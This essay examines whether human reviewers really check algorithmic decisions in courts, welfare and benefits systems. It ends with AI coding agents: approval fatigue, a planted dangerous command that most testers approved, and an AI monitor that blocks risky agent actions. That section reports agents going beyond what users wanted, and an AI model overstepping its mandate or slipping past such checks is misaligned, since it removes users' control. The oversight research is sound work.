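*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports on a randomised trial that Dane County, Wisconsin, ran to test how risk scores affect judges' real decisions. The researchers believe it was the first such trial. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime. A second set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a "signature bond", a written promise to return to court.

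From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk numbered cases as they arrived. The judicial officer at the first hearing, called a commissioner, received the scores and the recommendation only if the number ended in an even digit. In every case the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family or record.

The early data cover 1,891 people. Commissioners gave signature bonds to about three quarters of them, whether or not they saw the tool. But the tool did affect who received one, as Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*:

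| Share of cases | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond, although the tool recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail, although the tool recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The trial can show whether these changes made decisions more accurate, even though nobody knows how people who received cash bail would have behaved without it. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people, of whom 700 would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Random assignment makes this number about equal in the two groups. The commissioner gives signature bonds to 550 of the 700 without the tool and 570 with it. Researchers can count both numbers because these people got signature bonds and stayed out of trouble. With the tool, therefore, 20 fewer people received needless cash bail, and this difference would be the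 same if the unknown total were 650 or 750.

In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement. The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so they could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. Even that range showed that the tool would have imposed more needless cash bail than the commissioners did.

This seems to contradict the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm, but the two studies asked different questions. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so their comparison did not penalize an algorithm for being too strict. In the Dane County cases where commissioners did not see the tool's recommendation, the tool recommended cash bail about 36% of the time and commissioners imposed it about 25% of the time. A tool can rank people well and still recommend bail for too many of them. How much that matters depends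 on how bad one considers needless bail to be. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the commissioners preferable for violent crime if one needless bail decision is at least 0.35 times as bad as one missed offender. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results. Commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the commissioner saw the tool, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. Across all cases, however, 28% of people whose commissioner saw the tool and 27% of the others were later arrested for a new crime, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change either.

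The researchers' best guess is that the tool predicted risk poorly in Dane County and that bail itself had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even perfect predictions could have improved few outcomes. The commissioners had real influence over people's freedom but little over crime.

One hearing suggests that officials may use algorithmic advice to settle close calls. The prosecution wanted a $300 cash bond for a man with three pending cases, and the defence wanted a signature bond. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* quotes the commissioner calling it "a close call" before he followed the tool's advice and chose the signature bond. If an official uses advice only in close calls, it will change few decisions, and those changes will be the hardest to judge right or wrong.

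Officials in Dane County were more lenient than the tool, but judges in Utah were much harsher than it. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the same tool on 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Judges who did not see the tool's recommendation set cash bail against it in 52.7% of all cases, and those who saw it did so in 46.1%. When the tool recommended release, judges set cash bail about 80% of the time if they couldn't see the recommendation and about 72% of the time if they could. An override rate therefore depends on where local rules draw the line between release and bail, as well as on what judges know.

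### When staff noticed wrong scores

The best case for giving officials discretion comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Since 2016, staff who answer the county's child abuse hotline have seen a score from 1 to 20. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates the score from public records to predict whether the county will remove the child from home within two years. The staff decide whether to send an investigator. An investigation is the default for the highest scores, and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip it.

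For a while, a technical fault miscalculated some of the information that fed into the score, and staff saw wrong scores without knowing about the fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the score staff saw for each call with the correct scores, which were calculated later. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

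This is much closer to real oversight than most laboratory tests. The staff were experienced, the children were real, and nobody had told the staff to look for errors. Unlike Green and Chen's participants, they heard the caller's allegation and could look up the family's records themselves. A score based on faulty data might therefore contradict what they had just heard or read.

In the study, staff overrode wrong scores more often than right ones, an ability that separates the invented reviewer C from B. The study doesn't show that children were safer as a result. Even the correct score is only a prediction. Staff may also find it easier to spot a score that contradicts a family's file than a bias in the model, which would affect many files in the same way.

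*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines bias in four years of the hotline's decisions. If staff had followed the score alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. Under the staff's own decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, staff said they considered the family's whole situation and allowed for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

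The county never proposed to let the score decide every case, so the 20-point gap is hypothetical. The comparison also doesn't show whether staff treated families more equally with the tool than without it. A smaller gap would be a poor result if staff had achieved it by overlooking Black children in danger, and the study's findings on accuracy were less clear-cut than those on race. Still, the two studies together are good evidence that officials can correct an algorithm in ordinary work, provided they have their own source of information and somebody listens when they disagree.

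### Offices that almost always agree

Elsewhere, officials hardly ever depart from the machine. Published figures for three European systems come from the Spanish auditing group Eticas, from AlgorithmWatch and from the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group:

| System | What it assesses | How often officials changed the result |
|---|---|---|
| VioGén, Spain | The risk of further violence to someone who has reported a partner or former partner to the police | About 5% |
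| RisCanvi, Catalonia | The risk that a prisoner will reoffend, used in decisions such as parole | 3.2% |
| Profiling of unemployed people, Poland | Which of three groups a jobseeker belongs to, and so what help they can get | 0.58% |

A low override rate can come from a careful reviewer with an accurate machine, like the invented D, or from someone who approves everything, like A. For Poland, the second explanation is more convincing. A short questionnaire is unlikely to have put more than 99% of jobseekers in the right group. The clerks also said they rarely changed the result because they had no time to consider the details, feared trouble with their supervisors, and believed the process was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

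Override rates can also miss influence that officials have before the system calculates a result. Officials enter much of the information for all three systems, for example by recording a victim's answers or judging a prisoner's attitude. An official who expects the system to get a case wrong could change an answer, and this would not be recorded as an override. Officials therefore have more power than the table suggests. But an official who enters careless answers and then accepts the result has not checked anything.

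A wrong "low risk" rating from VioGén can lead to a woman's death, because the risk level determines how much protection the police provide. Officers can raise the level if they know something the questionnaire missed. The 5% figure doesn't show how often they should have raised it, since finding that out would require following up the women whose levels they left unchanged.

### Michigan: a second look with little to look at

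The 93% error rate for Michigan's unemployment system, MIDAS, came from a first review of about 22,000 fraud findings that the software had made alone. By 2017, the state had reviewed 62,784 findings. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 fully automated ones and 44% of the 22,589 in which a person had taken some part.

Staff may have handled the cases with stronger evidence, so the 44% is more informative than the gap. It means officials took part in almost 10,000 false accusations.

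The way MIDAS built its accusations may explain why officials did not stop more of them. It looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported, and sometimes spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month period. Someone who earned everything in the first month, lost the job and then claimed benefits could appear to have worked while claiming. The system sent questions to online accounts that many former claimants no longer checked, and treated silence as a reason to find fraud. An official who saw only an earnings mismatch and an unanswered questionnaire would have had little evidence in the claimant's favor.

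### Australia: staff who saw the error

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with averages between 2015 and 2019. The welfare agency took a person's yearly income from the tax office and divided it by 26 to estimate their earnings in each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, then claimed benefits in the second half and truthfully reported no income. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the student seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

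Before Robodebt, officials treated such a mismatch as a reason to investigate and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before. This change removed the human step that would have exposed the error.

Some staff noticed that the agency was raising debts people did not owe. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of her department about this in 2017. Government lawyers had already advised in 2014 that using averages in this way would be unlawful without a change in legislation. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, after the government had agreed to refund or cancel debts for more than 400,000 people. Taylor had the knowledge and the right intentions that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer, but she lacked the power to stop the letters.

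### The Netherlands: a score without reasons

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or demanded large repayments from them. From 2013, it used a model to score applications for the risk of error, and one input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the system did not show them why an application had scored highly.

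A reviewer in that position knows that something is supposed to be wrong but has to guess what. That encourages the reviewer to look for faults, and a determined official will often find one in a long application, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. The authority then applied the law so strictly that a small fault could cost a family its whole allowance for the year, often tens of thousands of euros.

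The algorithm was only part of this. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childminding agency, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until 2019. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in 2017 that it had treated one such group unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the advice. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

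More human review would not have protected most of these parents. A reviewer who demanded the money back over a missing signature was applying the rules as the authority and the courts then understood them. The people with enough influence to prevent the harm were those who wrote the rules, chose citizenship as an input or could have acted on Palmen's memo.

### Time, targets and blame

Officials who rarely override an algorithm may be responding sensibly to their working conditions. Suppose a caseworker has 40 files to finish in an eight-hour day, or 12 minutes for each. Agreeing with the algorithm's score takes two minutes. Disagreeing takes 30 minutes, half to read the file and half to write a justification. Each override therefore takes the time allotted to two and a half files, so a caseworker with a target has a strong reason to agree, even without automation bias.

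A duty to justify overrides does not always deter them. Kentucky's judges had to give reasons and still rejected most recommendations, while Polish clerks changed almost nothing. This may be because overriding is less risky for judges, who have secure positions and a strong tradition of independence, than for clerks, whose supervisors may ask about every changed result and never about the unchanged ones. Allegheny's hotline staff were somewhere in between. In interviews that Kawakami and colleagues published in 2022, they described pressure not to disagree with the score too often, but they still did so.

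Fear of blame can push officials either way. In Kentucky, judges became more lenient when the legislature shared responsibility for releases. If an algorithm labels someone high-risk, the same fear gives an official a reason to detain that person or refuse the claim, because no one will question the official about harm that didn't happen. McKay likewise notes that when a lender rejects an applicant, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. An agency that wants its staff to override the algorithm when they disagree with it would also have to review some decisions where they agreed, so that agreeing is no longer the safe choice.

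All of this takes staff, which many agencies are losing. Michigan's unemployment agency cut about a third of its workforce around the time it introduced MIDAS. FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture. He said in October 2026 that always keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because his agency no longer had the resources. He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back to the staff.

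Rojas was talking about AI agents and network security, not food assistance or farm loans. He also set conditions, including minimal privileges for the agents and continuous monitoring of the networks. At the same event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection argued for keeping humans in the loop. But a staff shortage affects benefit decisions in the same way. If the office with 12 minutes for each file loses a third of its caseworkers and receives as many claims as before, its letters will still carry an official's name, but the remaining caseworkers will have only eight minutes for each file.

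## What would make a reviewer's influence real?

A caseworker with eight minutes for each file needs more time, but time alone wouldn't have helped the Dutch tax officials, who could not see why the model had flagged an application, or Colleen Taylor, whose warnings about Robodebt did not stop the letters. Proposed remedies range from rearranging one screen to a public vote on whether an agency may use a system. Most of the experiments concern the small remedies because they are easier to test. The case for the large ones rests mainly on argument and experience in other industries.

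### Deciding before seeing the answer

A simple change is to hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. Researchers call this a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts a quick, habitual response. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such steps in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 participants who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. Some had to choose before an AI's suggestion appeared, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. With these designs, people followed wrong suggestions less often than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

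However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so an agency that chooses software by asking its staff what they like may reject the version that works best. The steps also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

Forcing people to think first can also make them reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague. People may start to defend an answer once they have committed to it.

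The gain in accuracy can also be small. In Green and Chen's study, workers did slightly better when they estimated a defendant's risk before seeing the algorithm's score, but they still did worse than the algorithm. Green lists this method among several that deserve more testing, which seems about right.

### Explanations that people can check

Explaining a machine's output to the people checking it made little difference to Green and Chen's workers or to the Dutch police officers. Explanations may even increase over-reliance, because people can take the presence of one as a sign that the machine is reliable.

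Explanations work better if they make an answer quicker to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Easy-to-follow explanations made people less likely to accept a wrong exit suggested by the AI when the maze was hard. Explanations made no difference in easy mazes, because people could check the answer just as quickly without one.

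By this reasoning, "the claimant missed three appointments" is a useful explanation of a fraud score, because a caseworker can open the file and find out why. A list of 40 weighted factors is not useful, because checking it takes longer than deciding the case from scratch. Even a good explanation covers only what the model used, so it will leave out a hospital stay that nobody entered into the system.

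Green also suggests tools that support a decision without recommending one. For example, a screen could show a claimant's earnings for each month next to the amounts they reported. An official using it could have seen that a student on benefits had earned all their money before claiming. Australia and Michigan used averages, which hid when people had earned their money.

### Time, training and planted errors

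If reading a file properly takes 15 minutes, a caseworker with 40 files to finish in an eight-hour day would need ten hours. Redesigning the screen doesn't change that, so the office must either hire a quarter more caseworkers or accept that staff will skim some files.

Green cites research showing that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. Training works best when people practise the situation they will face. Boeing did not originally require simulator training for the software involved in the two 737 Max crashes. According to Crootof and colleagues, it changed its position after pilots in tests used the wrong procedures for emergencies involving the software.

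Training should teach reviewers *when* the machine goes wrong, which a general warning to distrust it doesn't do. Distrust was valuable in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of American missiles was probably false and did not respond as his orders required. But Crootof and colleagues also describe the captain of the USS *John McCain*, who stopped trusting a faulty navigation system and often ran it in a backup manual mode. This switched off built-in safeguards and made the ship's later accident possible.

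An office can plant errors to find out whether its reviewers have learned this. A manager mixes files with known wrong answers into the ordinary queue, counts how many the reviewer catches, and removes them before they affect anybody. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. With planted errors, a manager can distinguish the invented reviewer A, who approves everything, from D, who studies every case but rarely finds a mistake, even though their override rates don't show the difference.

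The method needs a fair number of cases. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 57% and 83%. At 15 minutes each, those 50 files also take more than a day and a half of the reviewer's time. The office should also include files where it knows the machine is right, or a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything.

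Planting errors regularly may also give reviewers a reason to keep looking, because they expect to find mistakes. But managers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, so a reviewer may catch every misread payslip and still miss a bias that nobody in the office has noticed.

### Making it safe to disagree

A reviewer who spots an error may still have good reasons to let it stand. Many American states require doctors and pharmacists to consult an algorithm before they supply controlled drugs such as opioids. Researchers worry that one widely used score, NarxCare, flags cancer patients as people who go from doctor to doctor for drugs. The company behind NarxCare insists that the score doesn't replace a doctor's judgement, but a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. Crootof and colleagues call this a double bind and expect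 it to discourage doctors from correcting the score.

To address this problem, the state could promise not to prosecute a doctor who records a sound medical reason for departing from the score. Giving the doctor better information would not solve it. An office could count time spent on justified overrides towards a caseworker's target, so that careful overrides don't make the caseworker look slow.

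A second reader also helps if they don't know what the first one decided. Reading every file twice doubles the work, but rereading a random tenth of the approved files adds much less and lets the office estimate how many errors its reviewers approve.

Reviewers' disagreements are also more useful if someone collects them. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a diagnostic program might respond differently to a doctor who reports one error, the head of a practice who has noticed a pattern of errors, and a hospital that is deciding when staff should use the program. A single override corrects one case, but a record of 200 may show the developers what to fix, which brings the doctors' work into the learning loop.

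### Sending people the right cases

All these measures assume that a person looks at every case. In *learning to defer*, a method that Madras, Pitassi and Zemel set out in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), the program decides some cases itself and passes the others to a person. It learns from data which cases to pass on.

A simpler system passes on the cases where the machine is least certain. This ignores the possibility that the person would do no better. Learning to defer compares the two, and passes on a case if

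predicted chance that the person is right − predicted chance that the machine is right > *c*

where *c* is the cost of the person's time, measured in the same units as an error. The developers can also train the machine with this division of labour in mind. For each case in the training data, the program counts the machine's error if it keeps the case, or the person's error plus *c* if it passes the case on, and training reduces the total. The machine can then specialise in the cases it will keep.

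Here is an invented office with 1,000 claims:

| Type of claim | Number | Machine is right | Caseworker is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular pay | 700 | 98% | 92% |
| Irregular pay | 200 | 70% | 90% |
| Missing records | 100 | 60% | 55% |

The machine alone makes 114 errors, and the caseworker alone makes 121. If the machine refers every type of claim that it gets right less than 75% of the time, the caseworker reads 300 files and 79 errors remain. If it refers only the claims with irregular pay, the caseworker reads 200 files and 74 errors remain. Referring the hundred claims with missing records takes extra time and adds five errors, because the caseworker gets more of them wrong than the machine does.

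The weak point is the last column of the table, because filling it in requires cases that the caseworker decided and for which the office knows the right answer. With 50 such cases, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 points. At 50 cases per caseworker for each type of claim, an office with 20 caseworkers and ten types of claim would need 10,000 cases, plus another 500 for each new recruit. For bail decisions, even Angelova and colleagues' large dataset was not enough to show reliably which judges were the best.

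The method itself can also make the figures out of date. A caseworker who now sees only irregular pay loses practice at ordinary claims, as Bainbridge's operators lost practice at running their plants, and may get tired sooner. Deferral also means that the 800 people whose claims the machine keeps do not get a human decision, which is at least more honest than having a caseworker merely sign each one. In Europe, the office may therefore have to give these people the safeguards for solely automated decisions.

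### Proving it before adoption

Some systems are wrong so often that even an excellent reviewer cannot make their results reliable. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies that produced the system also blamed its operators. But the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, according to Green. At that rate, 96 of every 100 matches are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 90% of the wrong matches and accepts all four right ones still lets through about ten wrong ones.

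Green argues that the people who chose the system are more responsible for such an arrest than the officers who used it. He proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way to regulate government algorithms. Before an agency adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it would have to justify the choice in a written report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it.

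The report would have to show that the use is acceptable at all. Some uses should be banned however accurate they become, and Green counts police facial recognition among them. For the rest, the right division of work depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, which includes whether outsiders can inspect it:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
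|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides all or most of it | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

The agency would also need evidence that its reviewers can do the job. Green wants developers to test the system on lay people first, because that is quick and cheap, and then on practitioners in a laboratory. If the tests go well, the agency can adopt the system but must keep monitoring it, for instance by checking whether staff override it more often for one racial group. Oversight would be presumed ineffective until someone shows that it works. None of the 41 policies in his survey required such tests in advance.

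Approval could follow existing procedures. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have had to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use and get the city council's permission after a public meeting. American federal agencies already publish draft regulations and respond to comments, and Green would extend this to their algorithms.

The proposal puts the burden of proof on those who chose the system, and it would have exposed the reasoning behind Michigan's fraud accusations before they went out. But the agency writes the report on its own system, a council may approve a bad one, and the rare errors and time pressure of real work are hard to reproduce in laboratory tests. Monitoring after adoption may matter more than testing before it. Kentucky's judges drifted back to their old habits over several years, a change that a short trial would not have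 revealed.

European regulators have also become more sceptical. In a September 2025 paper on human oversight of automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, questioned common assumptions about how well people monitor such systems. It also described measures that developers and the organisations using the systems can take.

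### Railways, reactors and medical devices

Regulators in some industries have long treated the person and the machine as one system. Crootof and colleagues describe three American examples.

The rules for automatic train control are the most detailed. They require designers to keep the train's operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, to warn the operator before action is needed, and to report what the automation is doing and why. A screen may use no more than seven colours, and urgent information belongs in the centre. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with what happened. A benefits office under the same rule might record that it expects caseworkers to catch 70% of wrong scores, then plant errors and find that they catch 20%.

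After Three Mile Island, the nuclear regulator began requiring certain applicants for new reactors to submit a control room design that reflects the latest research on how people work with machines. Its guidelines on this are 563 pages long. The rules for medical devices are looser because hospitals and homes vary more than control rooms do. Makers of certain devices, such as machines that perform chest compressions, must test whether the intended users can operate them effectively. The guidance notes that the room may be dark or noisy, or contain several models of the same device.

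Crootof and colleagues draw lessons about the machine, the person and the organisation from these cases and from engineering research. A system should fail safely, hand over control smoothly and keep a record that investigators can use after an accident. In some emergencies, the machine should not hand over control, because the person would have too little time to react. The organisation needs a plan for failures and must not leave staff to choose between safety and cost on their own.

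Crootof and colleagues call the three examples successful, but they describe what the rules require without measuring how many accidents the rules prevented. They also acknowledge that the industries are unusual. Expert agencies regulate them heavily because mistakes can kill, and such costly rules may be harder to justify elsewhere.

The aim is also clearer on a railway, where everyone agrees that a crash is a failure and investigators can count crashes. If a reviewer's job is to make benefit decisions fair, people may disagree about which decisions failed. Crootof and colleagues raised this problem about the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act. They also objected that the draft made nobody responsible for the person and the machine together, because it split the duties between the company that builds a system and the organisation that uses it. The final Act partly closes that gap by requiring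 the organisation that uses the system to assign competent, trained people with authority.

### What careful review costs

Agencies usually buy these systems to save time, but most of the remedies use up the time saved. Suppose an office has 10,000 claims. An official needs 20 minutes to decide a claim unaided, two minutes to skim the file and accept the machine's score, and 22 minutes to decide first and then compare the decision with the score.

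| How the office works | Staff time |
|---|---|
| Officials decide everything unaided | 3,333 hours |
| Officials skim and accept the score | 333 hours |
| Officials decide first, then see the score | 3,667 hours |
| The machine decides four fifths, and officials decide the rest first and then see the score | 733 hours |

When officials decide each claim before seeing the machine's recommendation, the work takes longer than it would without a machine. The extra time can be worth it if the decisions improve, but an agency that promised savings of 90% cannot also promise that an official will consider every claim, because the savings come from officials no longer doing so.

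This objection is strong where errors do little harm and are easy to reverse. A decision to send a reminder letter doesn't need a 22-minute review. The objection is weaker where errors ruin people, because the work saved by skimming then has to be done elsewhere. Australia later had to undo its Robodebt debts, and the people it had accused had spent their own time looking for old payslips. A proper comparison would include that work, which never appears in an agency's budget.

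The last row of the table is a reasonable compromise for many offices, but only if the machine is good at deciding the claims it keeps and people can easily challenge the result. Otherwise the office saves 2,600 hours by neglecting most of its claimants.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

Users of AI agents face an extreme version of the workload problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. For a long time, it required the user's approval by default for each command or file change, which can mean hundreds of decisions a day. Most commands are harmless, but one might delete a database.

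Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Neither figure proves that users were careless, because if 97% of the commands were fine, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them.

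Planting an error can show whether a reviewer's influence is real. In one such test, arranged by Anthropic, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did not run anything harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

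An automated check, in which another AI model judges each action, blocked the same commands in 937 of the 1,053 cases, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected only six that it allowed. A tester and the check together would have stopped 943, less than one percentage point more than the check alone. If testers' rejections were independent of the check's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught six, so the typical tester added very little as a second reviewer.

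The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so owners of real projects may be more careful. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits when users let it run longer. But the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain by low stakes alone, since the stakes were equally low at the start of the session. Bainbridge's account of monitoring would predict such a fall.

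The automated check also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. It was therefore about 200 times as likely to block a harmful action as a harmless one. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the check would be worthwhile only if more than about one action in 200 was harmful. But when a harmless action is blocked, the agent usually only has to try again, while a harmful action may destroy a week's work, so the check can be worthwhile even when harmful actions are much rarer than that.

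Anthropic made the check the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. The agent can read files and edit within the project without it, but the check examines riskier actions. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Many users had already stopped approving every step. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions with its agents. According to Blockchain News, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

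One reading is that experienced users move from being in the loop to being on it, meaning they stop approving each step but watch and intervene when something looks wrong. That may be a better use of their attention, though the figures don't show whether the interruptions prevented harm or just redirected the work. Anthropic also notes that the product asked for approval by default, so part of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to give the agent more independence as they learn what it can do. People who dislike the agent probably leave before their 750th session, which could also account for some of the change.

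A reviewer's influence depends on what they have to approve as well as how often. According to Anthropic, users rejected only 3% of requests to run a command, but 39% of the plans proposed before work began. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since users may often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because they think the plan is dangerous. Still, a programmer can judge a plan from their own knowledge of the project, and does so once per task, when changing course is still easy, so a person who reads one plan carefully probably has more influence than one who approves 100 commands.

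The developers of these models still depend heavily on people. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that the share of code written by AI had become "meaningless" as a measure because AI now influences all of it, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He also described agents that help researchers build new models, but said that Google was still "pretty far from the end state" of AI that improves itself. People who work alongside an agent can do much more than approve finished code, which they may not have read. They can change the result by redirecting the agent halfway through a task.

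People will spend more of their time checking finished work as agents take on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Suppose an agent attempts ten three-hour tasks and a researcher needs half an hour to judge each result. The researcher spends five hours and gets nearly 14 hours' worth of good work. Spending only three minutes on each result would save four and a half hours, but the researcher would have little chance of telling the four or five successes from the failures.
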